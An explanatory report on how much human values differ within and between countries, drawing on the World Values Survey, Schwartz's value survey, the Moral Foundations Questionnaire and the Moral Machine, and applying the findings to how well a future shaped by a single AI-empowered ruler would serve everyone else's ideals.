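# How much human values differ across cultures, and what that means for a future decided by one actor

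## What a one-actor future is and what has to be compared

Human values differ between people and between countries, and social scientists have measured these differences for decades. The best-known effort is the World Values Survey (WVS), a series of national surveys that has run since 1981 in over 100 countries. Psychologists have added questionnaires about right and wrong, and economists have run experiments in which people from very different societies divide money. More recently, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have asked how good the long-run future would be by everyone else's ideals if one person or small group could decide it by their own. The findings on how much values differ can help answer that question.

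Nobody has that kind of power today. Rose Hadshar (2025) writes in *Extreme power concentration* that almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns even 1%. Hadshar worries that advanced AI could concentrate power much further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which a single country or coalition becomes much stronger than the rest of the world combined and so becomes a de facto world government. Such a government could last an extremely long time, because it would have no rival states and its AI supporters, unlike human ones, might stay loyal permanently.

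### A ruler and a nurse

Suppose one ruler controls every army, factory and rocket, and so decides what happens to all the resources humanity will ever reach. He is decent, and makes sure everyone on Earth has food, a home, good doctors and a free choice of how to live. But he loves wilderness most, and he orders that every planet around other stars stay untouched forever. A nurse in another country has a good life and no complaint about how he treats her, but she would have filled those planets with towns and families if the choice were hers.

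The case is invented, but people do disagree in this way. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, mentions environmentalist views on which the only good outcome may be to keep most of the reachable universe as a nature preserve. On other views, such a preserve would waste most of the value anyone could have created.

The nurse lives in a *one-actor future*, a future whose main features follow from the values of one person or one small, like-minded group. A small group can count as one actor because its members will probably resemble each other. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that people who seize power together, such as employees of a single AI company, are likely to be close-knit and to share a background. Thousands of rulers from all over the world would not count as one actor, because they would have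 to bargain with each other.

A person's *ideal future* is the one they would choose if they controlled all resources and nobody could object. In a one-actor future, the ruler gets their ideal future. *Value captured* is the value a person gets from somebody else's ideal future, as a share of what they would get from their own.

Expressing a future's value as a share requires a zero and a maximum. Forethought sets human extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach at 1, and uses gambles to place other futures on the scale. The same method works for one person's values. For the nurse, extinction is 0% and her own ideal is 100%. If she is indifferent between the ruler's future for certain and a coin toss between her ideal and extinction, the ruler's future is worth 50% to her. If she is indifferent when the gamble offers a one-in-ten chance of her ideal and otherwise extinction,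 it is worth 10%. The figure is negative if she thinks extinction would be better than the ruler's future. Some people will refuse to rank such gambles, and Forethought accepts that not every reasonable moral view allows values to be measured this way.

This report scores a future separately by each person's own values. Forethought's essays instead use a single correct morality as the standard, which one essay defines as whatever its author would endorse on reflection.

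### Facts, means and ends

Disagreements that seem to be about values are often about something else, such as facts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), two people may disagree about the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects. Good enough evidence could end that disagreement.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, writing in the 1940s, set disagreement in belief apart from disagreement in attitude, where people want things that cannot all happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* retells his example of a union and a company that argue about wages. The two sides may hold different beliefs about the cost of living, or about how much the company could pay and still make a profit. Let them settle every one of those points. If the union still wants higher wages and the company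 still doesn't, the ethical dispute is as open as before. (Stevenson also has a humbler case, of two friends who want to dine together, one of them somewhere with music and the other somewhere quiet.)

Disagreement about means falls under belief in Stevenson's scheme, since whether clinics or cash grants save more lives is a factual question. It deserves separate treatment because agreement about means is easy to mistake for agreement about what is worth having for its own sake. Nearly everyone favours health, wealth and personal freedom. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that these goods help with almost any goal, so people with very different goals will all want them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a Christian. Both work to reduce poverty now. Given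 far more control, the utilitarian might replace human beings with efficient systems for producing pleasure, and the Christian might devote most resources to the glory of God. Each would regard the other's future as a radical loss.

When resources are plentiful, most disputes about means stop mattering, because a government that can pay for both a hospital and a forest doesn't have to rank them. Disputes about facts should shrink as well, at least if AI advisers become as capable as many researchers expect. Neither change helps the nurse, because the value she captures is limited by her disagreement with the ruler about ends. However rich the ruler becomes, a planet cannot be both untouched and full of towns, and the two of them cannot settle which is better by learning more facts about planets.

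Abundance may even widen the gap. Forethought compares someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasant experience with someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants. Today both recommend much the same improvements, such as better health. Once technology allows people to shape a life very precisely towards one aim, the first might end up with something like undifferentiated bliss and hardly any wants, which the second would not recognise as a good life. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted by AI Impacts, compares this to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share the same track for many stops, so a passenger going to one of those stops can take any of them, but the lines then split towards opposite ends of the map.

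One qualification is that people with different goals can sometimes both get what they want. Katja Grace, the AI Impacts page's main author, gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would please them both, unless there is too little energy for both projects. Another qualification is that good advice can correct a ruler only if he wants it. Forethought observes that politicians today mostly pick advisers who already share their outlook. A ruler who did the same might act on false beliefs for a very long time, which could spoil the future by his own values as well as by the nurse's.

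Nobody has a good estimate of how much present disagreement concerns ends. In 1954 the philosopher Richard Brandt published a study of the Hopi, a Native American people, and concluded that some of their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways that factual beliefs could not explain. Later philosophers pointed to work by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on the American South, where a culture of honour permits harsh responses to minor insults. This difference between Southerners and Northerners seems unlikely to come from ignorance of some fact. But these philosophers call their conclusion tentative, since more careful reflection might close the gap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats any confident estimate as premature. Survey results can therefore mislead, because a wide gap between two countries may come from different beliefs about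 the world, and close agreement may only show that people value things that are useful for many different ends.

### What people would accept and what they would choose

The nurse accepts the ruler's future and might vote for it over today's world. The value captured could still be low, because it is measured against her ideal rather than against the present.

In Forethought's "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it as they please. They are very happy, free to do almost anything that harms nobody, and able to choose among many cultures. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Most readers would presumably welcome this future. The description leaves open whether a hundred billion is the best number of people, what their happiness consists of, what rights digital minds have and what happens to other galaxies. Two people who both welcome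 it could still want opposite things on every one of these points.

Arguments about one-actor futures tend to shift between two standards, whether people would live decently and whether they would get most of what they would have chosen. An online essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, makes a guardedly optimistic case for putting one human in charge of superintelligent AI (ASI). It argues that people tend to become better in good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances possible. In the accompanying debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, the hopeful side adds that a ruler who cares about other people's wellbeing even slightly more than he wants them to suffer can tell the AI to make their lives better. A critic replies that a lone ruler can shape the future however he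 likes, including in ways that others would find very poor. Both sides may well be right. If the goodwill argument holds, most people would live decently under the ruler, but it gives no reason to expect them to get most of what they would have chosen.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how much one person, on reflection, would value a universe that somebody else had optimised, which is nearly what value captured measures. He thinks a great many humans would create a future far better than a worthless one. He also warns against dwelling on the question, because anyone who assumes that small differences in values ruin everything will end up trusting no one else with power, and perhaps not even their own later self, whose values a good book might have changed. That is a fair warning about how to treat other people, but it doesn't make the differences any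 smaller, and how much value would be lost because of them is partly an empirical question.

First reactions could make value captured look lower than it is, just as polite acceptance could make it look higher. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Holden Karnofsky observes that descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien, largely because of how such descriptions work. Someone who recoils from another person's utopia may therefore be reacting to the description rather than to the future it describes.

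### Linear values and diminishing returns

Whether the nurse loses a little or nearly everything depends on how much she cares about scale.

Most everyday wants show *diminishing returns*, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before. A first winter coat keeps you warm, a second is useful when the first is wet, and a tenth goes unused. With *linear values*, each extra unit adds as much as the one before, however many there already are. Someone who wants stray dogs to find homes may care about the two-hundredth dog exactly as much as the first. For them, twice the money does twice the good if it rescues twice as many dogs.

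If the nurse's values have diminishing returns, a happy and populous Earth may give her most of what she could want, so she would lose little if the other planets stayed empty. If her values are linear, she would lose an enormous amount. Forethought counts about 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, so on a linear view, even an ideal society across the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on a view with an upper limit to value and 0.0001 on a view without one. Forethought finds it somewhat plausible that most people today have diminishing returns and care little about distant galaxies, but adds that great wealth or long reflection might change that.

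The ruler's own values matter in the same way. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) works through an example with invented numbers. One decision-maker has $100 trillion and three things to spend it on:

- basics such as food and shelter, with steeply diminishing returns
- simulated copies of himself, which he values linearly
- a good that everybody values linearly, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people, though a dollar of it is worth five billion times less to him than a dollar of copies

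The single actor buys basics until the next dollar would do more for him if spent on copies, which happens at $400. He spends the rest on copies and nothing on the good that he and everyone else value, because he can always buy another copy. If the same total were split equally among 10 billion people with the same pattern of wants, and they agreed to pool their money, $99 trillion would go to the shared good, because each person's dollar would be matched by everyone else's and so provide $10 billion of it.

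A ruler can therefore sincerely share a value with the rest of humanity and never act on it. We can predict what he would do if he controlled everything only if we know what he ranks first and whether he would ever have enough of it.

### The steps of the judgement

Judging a one-actor future by other people's values takes several steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier.

1. Choose a measure of values. Surveys, value scales and moral questionnaires pick up different things, and the choice affects how large any gap appears.
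2. Calculate how far apart people are, both within countries and between them. The result shows whether it matters much that the ruler is a foreigner, or whether a ruler from the nurse's own street could be just as distant from her.
3. Compare the ideals that would shape a future: religion, family and sex, fair shares, who counts morally, rule by one strong leader, what happiness is, and whether people should alter themselves or settle space. An average distance can hide one fatal difference. Forethought suggests that the value of a future may work like a product of several factors, and gives six scores, 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78 and their product is 0.021.
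4. Place the likely decision-makers among everyone else. Whoever gains this much power will not be a random member of the human race. Even the hopeful side of the online debate, which puts thoroughly malevolent people at under 1% of humanity, thinks they are overrepresented in positions of power.
5. Test whether the differences would last. Some might fade once everyone is rich, and others might fade, or grow, once people have learned the facts, heard the arguments and thought them through.
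6. Estimate value captured from whatever differences remain, with separate answers for people whose values are linear and people whose values have diminishing returns.

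## Choosing a measure of values: world surveys, value scales and moral questionnaires

No standard instrument for measuring values includes a question about what a person would do with unlimited resources. The questions are about God, abortion, honesty, chastity, pay and runaway cars, and any estimate of how far the nurse's ideal future lies from the ruler's has to start from the answers. Because he is decent and she is content, they could easily give the same answers even if they disagreed about what to do with other planets, which no standard question mentions.

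### The World Values Survey and its map

The WVS has the broadest coverage. Teams in each country give a national sample the same long questionnaire on subjects from religion and family to politics and science. Its seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, and a sister project in Europe together reached more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*.

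Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the survey, and Christian Welzel, its vice-president, used the answers to place countries on a map with two axes. The University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* lists the ten questions behind it. Five of them make up the axis from traditional to secular-rational values: how important God is in the respondent's life (from 1 to 10), whether abortion is ever justifiable (also from 1 to 10), how proud they are of their nationality, whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and which qualities children should learn at home. For the last question, a quality counts 1 if the respondent picks it and 2 if not, and the score is religious faith plus obedience, minus both independence and determination. Scores run from −2, for a respondent who picks only faith and obedience ((1 + 1) − (2 + 2)), to 2, for one who picks only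 independence and determination.

The axis from survival to self-expression values uses five more questions: how happy the respondent is, whether they have signed a petition, whether they think homosexuality is ever justifiable, whether they think most people can be trusted, and which two of four national goals matter most to them. On the goals question, someone who picks order and stable prices scores 1, someone who picks free speech and more say in government scores 3, and someone who picks one from each pair scores 2. Factor analysis then finds which answers rise and fall together from country to country, and turns the national averages into two coordinates that place each country on the map.

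Inglehart found that the two axes account for over half of the variation between countries in more than twenty measures of basic values, and the same axes appeared again when 23 more countries were added to the data (*Exploring the Unknown*, 2011). The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that countries' relative positions have been very stable since the early 1980s. But the map is a poor guide to the values that countries share, because factor analysis works on differences, and a question that every country answered alike would not affect the result.

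The survival axis also mixes values with other things. It includes happiness, which is a mood, and trust in strangers, which is partly a belief about those strangers. In the Denver list, the closest correlate of survival values across 65 societies is dissatisfaction with household finances, at 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two countries may therefore be far apart on this axis partly because one of them is poor. The survey's organisers describe the general drift towards secular and self-expression values as moral progress, but that judgement reflects the values of one corner of the map, and a devout respondent in the opposite corner might call the same drift decline.

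For a one-actor future, the WVS is most useful for showing how much religion in public life, which sexual morals and how much obedience people would tolerate. It provides little evidence about how big or how strange a future they would choose. A country's position on the map also doesn't show what any one citizen thinks. Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, warn against inferring individuals' values from national scores, because most of the variation in values lies between people within the same country.

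The newest survey answers are only partly public. Wave 8 began in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand, and the World Values Survey (2025) planned to cover more than 80 countries and give national teams access to the data first. *World Values Survey* (2026), by the Greek research organisation diaNEOsis, reported the Greek results in April 2026 but postponed comparisons with other countries until those countries had published theirs. That month, the list of datasets on the World Values Survey website still ended with wave 7. The World Values Survey and the European Values Study agreed to work together in Europe, where *Survey 2026*, from the European Values Study, reports that the first country began interviewing only in December 2025. Worldwide comparisons therefore still rely mostly on answers from 2017 to 2022.

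### Schwartz's ten values and their shared order

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz asks people about principles instead of issues. His survey lists 56 or 57 specific values, such as honesty, social justice and wealth, each with a short explanation. People rate each one as a guiding principle in their own life, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Averaging the ratings of related items gives a score for each of ten basic values.

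Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values serve similar motives, so a person who cares about one usually cares about the next. Values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict with each other. This pattern appears almost everywhere, even where people disagree about which values matter most.

They disagree about that less than one might think. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared average ratings in 13 nations with representative or nearly representative samples, then checked the result against about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54. In the 13 nations the order was:

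1. benevolence: being helpful, honest and loyal to the people close to you
2. self-direction: thinking and choosing for yourself
3. universalism: justice, equality and concern for everyone, outsiders included (tied with self-direction)
4. security: safety and stability
5. conformity: self-restraint and keeping to the rules
6. achievement: success by society's standards
7. hedonism: pleasure
8. stimulation: novelty and excitement
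9. tradition: respect for religious and cultural customs
10. power: wealth and control over others

On average, a nation's ratings correlated at 0.92 with the mean ratings of the other nations. Chile had the lowest correlation, at 0.80. The average correlation was 0.90 among teachers and 0.91 among students, and power was the lowest-ranked value in all three sets of ratings.

African samples were the main exception. Their mean correlation with the worldwide average was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students, and every black African sample put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight. Some of this came from bad data. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers didn't separate several of the ten values, perhaps because rating abstract words on a nine-point scale is an odd task. But the African samples agreed closely with one another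 (0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students), and random error wouldn't produce that. There seems to be a second common ordering of values that doesn't show up in the worldwide average.

The nurse can take some comfort from the shared order, because a ruler who put power first would be at odds with how nearly everyone on Earth describes themselves. But a high correlation leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Teachers' and students' values correlate at 0.93, yet the two groups differ significantly on eight of the ten values. The words are also abstract enough to cover opposite aims. Two people who both put benevolence first may each be thinking of their own family. Universalism, in Schwartz's scheme, includes both protecting nature and justice between people, so the ruler who wants untouched planets and the nurse who wants families on them could get the same score.

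### Moral foundations

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) measures what people judge to be right and wrong, whereas Schwartz's survey measures what they live by. The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed the MFQ. They think people are born with a rough draft of morality that each culture edits, and they originally proposed five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The first questionnaire had 30 items. In half of them, people rated how relevant a consideration is to deciding whether an act is wrong, and in the other half they rated how much they agreed with a moral statement.

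In 2023, *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, introduced a replacement, the MFQ-2. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the kind of society that most psychological research has studied.) The researchers wrote 116 candidate statements, cut them to 50 after trials in five countries, then tested those on 3,902 people in 19 other nations and kept 36. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them, and the questionnaire produces six average scores.

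There are six because the new version splits fairness into *equality* and *proportionality*. Equality means equal treatment and equal outcomes, as in "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." Proportionality means reward according to contribution, as in "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." Scores on the two were only weakly correlated, which suggests they are separate concerns. The correlation averaged 0.21 and ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. So knowing that a ruler "believes in fairness" tells you very little about how they would distribute resources.

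Care is widely shared, with national averages between 3.62 and 4.38 in every country except Japan (3.03). Purity varied far more, from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt, and was the foundation most closely linked to a country's cultural distance from the United States (0.43, against 0.15 to 0.25 for the other five). How the foundations group together also varies by country. In American data, care and equality tend to form one cluster and the remaining foundations another, which matches the familiar divide between liberals and conservatives. Atari and colleagues found a similar split in Ireland and New Zealand, but in most of the 19 nations all six foundations formed a single cluster.

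Foundation scores can help predict which acts people would want a future to forbid, and whether a ruler's rules on sex or loyalty would disgust them. They are much worse at predicting what people would want more of. A typical care item is the statement that everyone should care for people in emotional pain. Someone who agrees might want a small world without suffering or a galaxy full of happy people, and no item distinguishes these preferences.

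Researchers still dispute whether the foundations are the right categories. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* notes that the five-part structure of the original questionnaire did not hold in a study of 27 countries. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, found that the structure did hold across 30 societies, though individual items carried different weight in Western and non-Western ones. Atari and colleagues object that this test sorted all societies into just two groups.

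The MFQ-2 does better, but its results have also been mixed. *The immorality of too much money*, a later study in 20 nations, checked whether items for the same foundation produce consistent answers. In Belgium the consistency coefficient was 0.88 for care but 0.68 for both purity and proportionality, just under the usual minimum of 0.70. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) used the MFQ-2 with 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana to test whether the foundations divide into those that protect individuals and those that bind groups.

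### Cooperation and runaway cars

One rival theory, morality as cooperation, holds that moral rules exist to solve problems that arise whenever people live together. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested it in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), using anthropologists' written accounts of 60 societies rather than a questionnaire. They looked for moral judgements on seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They found 962 judgements, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where openly stealing from others could win admiration as a show of dominance.

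Social science rarely finds agreement this close to universal. But the agreement is only that each behaviour is good, and it leaves open which should take priority when they conflict, such as when an official could give a cousin a job. The theory also suggests that the agreement may be a weaker guide to what a single ruler would value. If people value cooperation because they need one another, a ruler with loyal machines and no rivals has lost the original reason to value it. Similarly, Schwartz and Bardi explain the shared ranking of values they found by what groups need from their members to survive. A ruler raised among other people would presumably keep these values anyway, at least for a while, but nobody knows whether they would last for millions of years.

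The Moral Machine, an online game, made people choose between values, whereas ratings let them call everything important. Players saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and decided which of two groups it should kill. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each country, they measured nine preferences, each showing how much more often players spared one kind of character than another. Players in most places spared humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

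The strength of these preferences varied, and 130 countries with enough players fell into three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consisted largely of Latin American countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one. This is useful evidence on whose lives count for more, but it is easy to read too much into it. Saving five pedestrians instead of one shows that a player thinks more deaths are worse than fewer, but it doesn't show that the player wants a trillion extra people to exist.

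### How the measures fail

The choice of measure depends partly on who answered it. Moral Machine players were volunteers, many of them young men who had been to college. Much of the data behind the first MFQ came from visitors to YourMorals, an academic website, and its early comparison of East and West used only people who answered in English. In the meta-analysis *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, Castilla-Estévez cautions that the site may bias the results. The MFQ-2 team recruited more carefully, but they warned that respondents had to be educated enough to complete an online survey, as PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports.

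In Schwartz and Bardi's 13 nations, the South African sample consisted of employed white people in a single town, and it matched the worldwide ranking better than any of the other twelve (0.97). The black African samples, all teachers or students, were the ones that fitted badly. Anyone who looked only at the 13 nations would have concluded that South Africa was unusually typical.

People also describe themselves favourably in surveys. In the 2025 Greek survey, 92% of respondents said they always or usually vote, but turnout at the June 2023 national election was 53%. Out-of-date electoral rolls might explain a little of that gap. Schwartz and Bardi are more optimistic about their own scale, since its ratings predict voting choices and environmental behaviour, among other things. That is somewhat reassuring about ordinary life, but nobody has tested the ratings against the behaviour of a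 person with unlimited power.

Translation adds another difficulty. When Atari and two colleagues took the first MFQ to Iran, they struggled with the item about calling some acts wrong because they are "unnatural". Even a perfect translation may touch on different things in different places, and the technical name for what a questionnaire then lacks is *measurement invariance*. It has three levels:

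- The same items must belong together in every country.
- Each item must respond equally strongly to the underlying concern.
- Two people with the same underlying concern must give the same answer to the item, wherever they live.

National averages are comparable only if the third level holds, at least approximately. Suppose Chileans and Egyptians care equally about purity, but the phrase "treated like a temple" sounds religious in one language and suggests physical fitness in the other. Their average answers will then show a moral difference that doesn't exist.

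The MFQ-2 study tested this. With six items per foundation and 19 nations, each foundation has 114 starting levels that should match, though a common rule of thumb allows mismatches in up to 25% of them. The share of mismatches was 5.3% for care, 11.4% for proportionality, 16.7% for authority, 21.9% for equality and 24.6% for loyalty, which barely passed. Purity failed with 39.5%, and its item about the body as a temple matched worst. Atari and colleagues therefore advise caution with national purity scores. Countries also appeared to differ most on purity, the least comparable scale. Some of that difference is surely real, but the purity items most closely related to one another are about chastity and virginity, so a high national score may mostly reflect strict views on sex.

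A questionnaire can pass the test and still be distorted by a habit that affects all items alike. Some people use the top of any scale freely and others stay near the middle, a difference researchers call response style. In the MFQ-2 data, Egypt had the highest average on five of the six foundations, and Japan had the lowest on five. Egyptians may feel more strongly about nearly everything in morality, including both equality and unequal reward, or they may just tick higher numbers.

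Schwartz and Bardi dealt with the same problem by shifting each sample's ratings so that every nation had the same overall mean. The published MFQ-2 averages allow a similar correction, by subtracting each country's mean across all six foundations:

| Country | Care, as reported | Purity, as reported | Mean of all six | Care, corrected | Purity, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt | 4.38 | 4.19 | 4.18 | +0.20 | +0.01 |
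| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.51 | 3.33 | +0.68 | −0.82 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.63 | 2.73 | +0.30 | −0.10 |

In the scores as reported, people in Egypt care most and people in Japan least. After the correction, Ireland ranks first and Egypt last. The purity gap between Egypt and Japan shrinks from 1.56 points to 0.11, and the gap between Egypt and Ireland falls by about half, from 1.68 to 0.83.

Whether to use the corrected or uncorrected scores depends on the question. The correction assumes that every nation has the same total amount of moral concern, so if Egyptians really do care more about everything, it removes that difference. The corrected scores are probably the better guide for predicting a one-actor future, since what a ruler does with his resources depends much more on which values he puts first than on how strongly he endorses them all. The strength of people's feelings also matters for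 deciding whether they would find his future intolerable, but answers on a five-point scale from 19 countries are weak evidence of that strength.

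## Calculating how far apart people and countries are

On the corrected scores, Ireland and Egypt are 0.83 points apart on purity. Whether that is a lot depends on how much people within each country differ. If nearly everyone scored within a tenth of a point of their national average, the two populations would hardly overlap. But scores in both countries probably run from 1 to 5, in which case many Irish people score closer to the Egyptian average than to the Irish one.

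### Splitting the variation

The usual yardstick is *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. The variance of a value among all the world's people is the sum of two parts: how far country averages lie from the world average, and how far people lie from the average of their own country. The *between-country share*, r, is the first part divided by the total:

r = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

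r would be 0 if all countries had the same average, and 1 if countries differed but people within each country always agreed.

If the total variance is 1, the part between countries is r and the part within them is 1 − r. The squared difference between the scores of two people picked at random from a population is, on average, twice the population's variance, because both people's departures from the mean contribute to it. That average is 2 for two people from anywhere in the world and 2(1 − r) for two people from the same country. For compatriots, it is therefore 1.8 when r = 0.10 and 1.2 when r = 0.40.

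Suppose the nurse could require that the ruler come from her own country, but could not choose the person. For a value with r = 0.10, this would reduce the expected squared distance between her score and the ruler's by only a tenth. If scores follow a bell curve, a random compatriot would be closer to her on that value than a random human being about 52% of the time. With r = 0.40, it would be about 59%.

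These are averages over all possible nurses, and a particular nurse might be closer to a foreigner than to a compatriot. Suppose r is 0.10, her country's average is 0.3 above the world average, and she is 0.5 below the world average. Her expected squared distance is then 1.54 from a random compatriot and 1.25 from a random person anywhere in the world.

### What the surveys find

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, looked at how much people agree within and across countries, using three datasets that measure values in different ways:

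- Schwartz's value survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- a questionnaire that asks people how much they resemble short portraits of others, with 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries
- the WVS, with 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries

Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and concluded that strong claims about culture determining values are wrong. Values to do with autonomy, relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere. Only conformity values followed the pattern one would expect if a culture were a set of meanings that compatriots share. They also ruled out response style and the habit of rating oneself against one's neighbours as explanations for their findings.

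*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) summarizes earlier research as showing that country explains on average only 2–12% of the variation among individuals. An r of 0.10 is therefore near the top of the usual range for basic values, and 0.40 is far outside it. The share can be larger for other subjects. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) cites estimates from 2% to 36% for different aspects of life, with religion and sexuality among the most variable.

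Countries may also disagree about what abstract values require, even when the share for those values is low. Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a value such as equality or loyalty mattered. The behaviour they described differed between the three countries, though it also varied a lot within each. In a second study, students could usually match behaviour from another country to the right value, so they understood the value in much the same way but thought of different examples. The article also mentions that people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans do but support equality between men and women less.

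### The dispute over the map

In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Inglehart and Welzel (2010) say almost the opposite of Fischer and Schwartz, writing that cross-national differences "dwarf the differences within given societies". For instance, the proportion of people who call God very important in their lives ranges from 3% in the most secular countries to 98% in the most traditional. Their map of the world's values includes an oval showing the average standard deviation (the square root of the variance) within countries, and it covers a tiny part of the map. Most nationalities are at least one or two standard deviations away from the Italians.

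The map's two axes account for more than 70% of the variation between country averages on ten survey questions. Part of the dispute comes from a common misreading of this figure as 70% of the variation among people. Averaging a thousand Italians into one point removes the differences among them before the analysis begins. If a tenth of the variation on a typical question lies between countries (r = 0.10), the axes capture 70% of that tenth, so a country's place on the map accounts for about 7% of the variation among people. Even if r were 0.40, it would account for only 28%.

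Inglehart and Welzel's oval doesn't involve this error, because it describes individuals. Its flaw is that it compares one standard deviation with the full range between the most extreme countries. On a map of 50 countries with r at 0.40 on both axes, the outermost countries would typically be about 3.7 within-country standard deviations apart on each axis, and an oval one standard deviation across would fill about 6% of the map. The oval would look tiny even though 60% of all the variation would be inside countries. The choice of questions also matters, because the map relies on subjects such as God and homosexuality, which separate countries unusually well.

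In *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt reply directly to Inglehart and Welzel. Earlier work by Magun and Rudnev had found that European countries' averages on Schwartz's value dimensions differ by much less than two standard deviations. In the new study, the three researchers sorted 61,299 people from 33 countries into six classes by their whole pattern of answers. Every country contained all six classes, in different proportions. The largest class, with 38% of people, had the least pronounced preferences. This is good evidence against treating the people of a European country as if they all had the same values, but it is weaker evidence about the world, because the sample excludes countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria and so misses some of the widest gaps.

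Schwartz has since argued that a society can have a culture even when its members agree little about values. He now defines culture as the priorities built into a society's laws, schools, workplaces and customs, rather than something in individuals' minds. These priorities put pressure on people whether or not they agree with them, and national averages can reveal the direction of that pressure even when individuals differ widely. This seems a reasonable defence of studying cultures, but it doesn't help much in predicting a future decided by one actor. A ruler who controls the institutions can escape or redirect their pressure, so his personal values probably matter more than his country's average.

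### Cultural distance between two countries

A single world figure for r says nothing about particular pairs of countries. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, measure these with a statistic from population genetics called the fixation index, or FST. They treat each survey question as a gene and each answer as a variant of it. For one question and two countries,

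FST = (H_T − H_g) ÷ H_T

where H_T is how often two people from the combined population give different answers, and H_g is how often two people from the same country do. Suppose two-thirds of one country answer yes and two-thirds of another, equally large, answer no. Two compatriots disagree 44% of the time and two people from the combined population 50% of the time, so FST is (0.50 − 0.44) ÷ 0.50, or about 0.11. If everyone in one country said yes and everyone in the other said no, it would be 1. It is really the between-country share again, for a world of two countries.

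Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged FST over the questions in two waves of the WVS, which covered 170,247 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014. To limit the effect of response style, they merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important". The measure therefore registers opposite views but misses differences in strength. Some of the results are:

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
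| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

The United States and China are 0.150 apart. Egypt is the country culturally farthest from the United States, but even between those two, more than three-quarters of the variation is within each country. These distances are still not trivial. On the same statistic, *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* puts cultural differences between ethnolinguistic groups at about ten times the genetic differences.

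The scale isn't linear, so a score of 0.2 is not twice the distance of 0.1. Two countries at the same distance from a third may also be far from each other. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and from China (0.186 and 0.182), but the distance between them is 0.261, more than any country's distance from the United States.

Regions also differ more within some countries than others. The average distance between regions is 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China and 0.11 in India, so two Indian regions differ on average about as much as the United States and Japan. A nurse from Kerala might not feel that a ruler from Punjab was a compatriot.

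### Overlap, and how small differences add up

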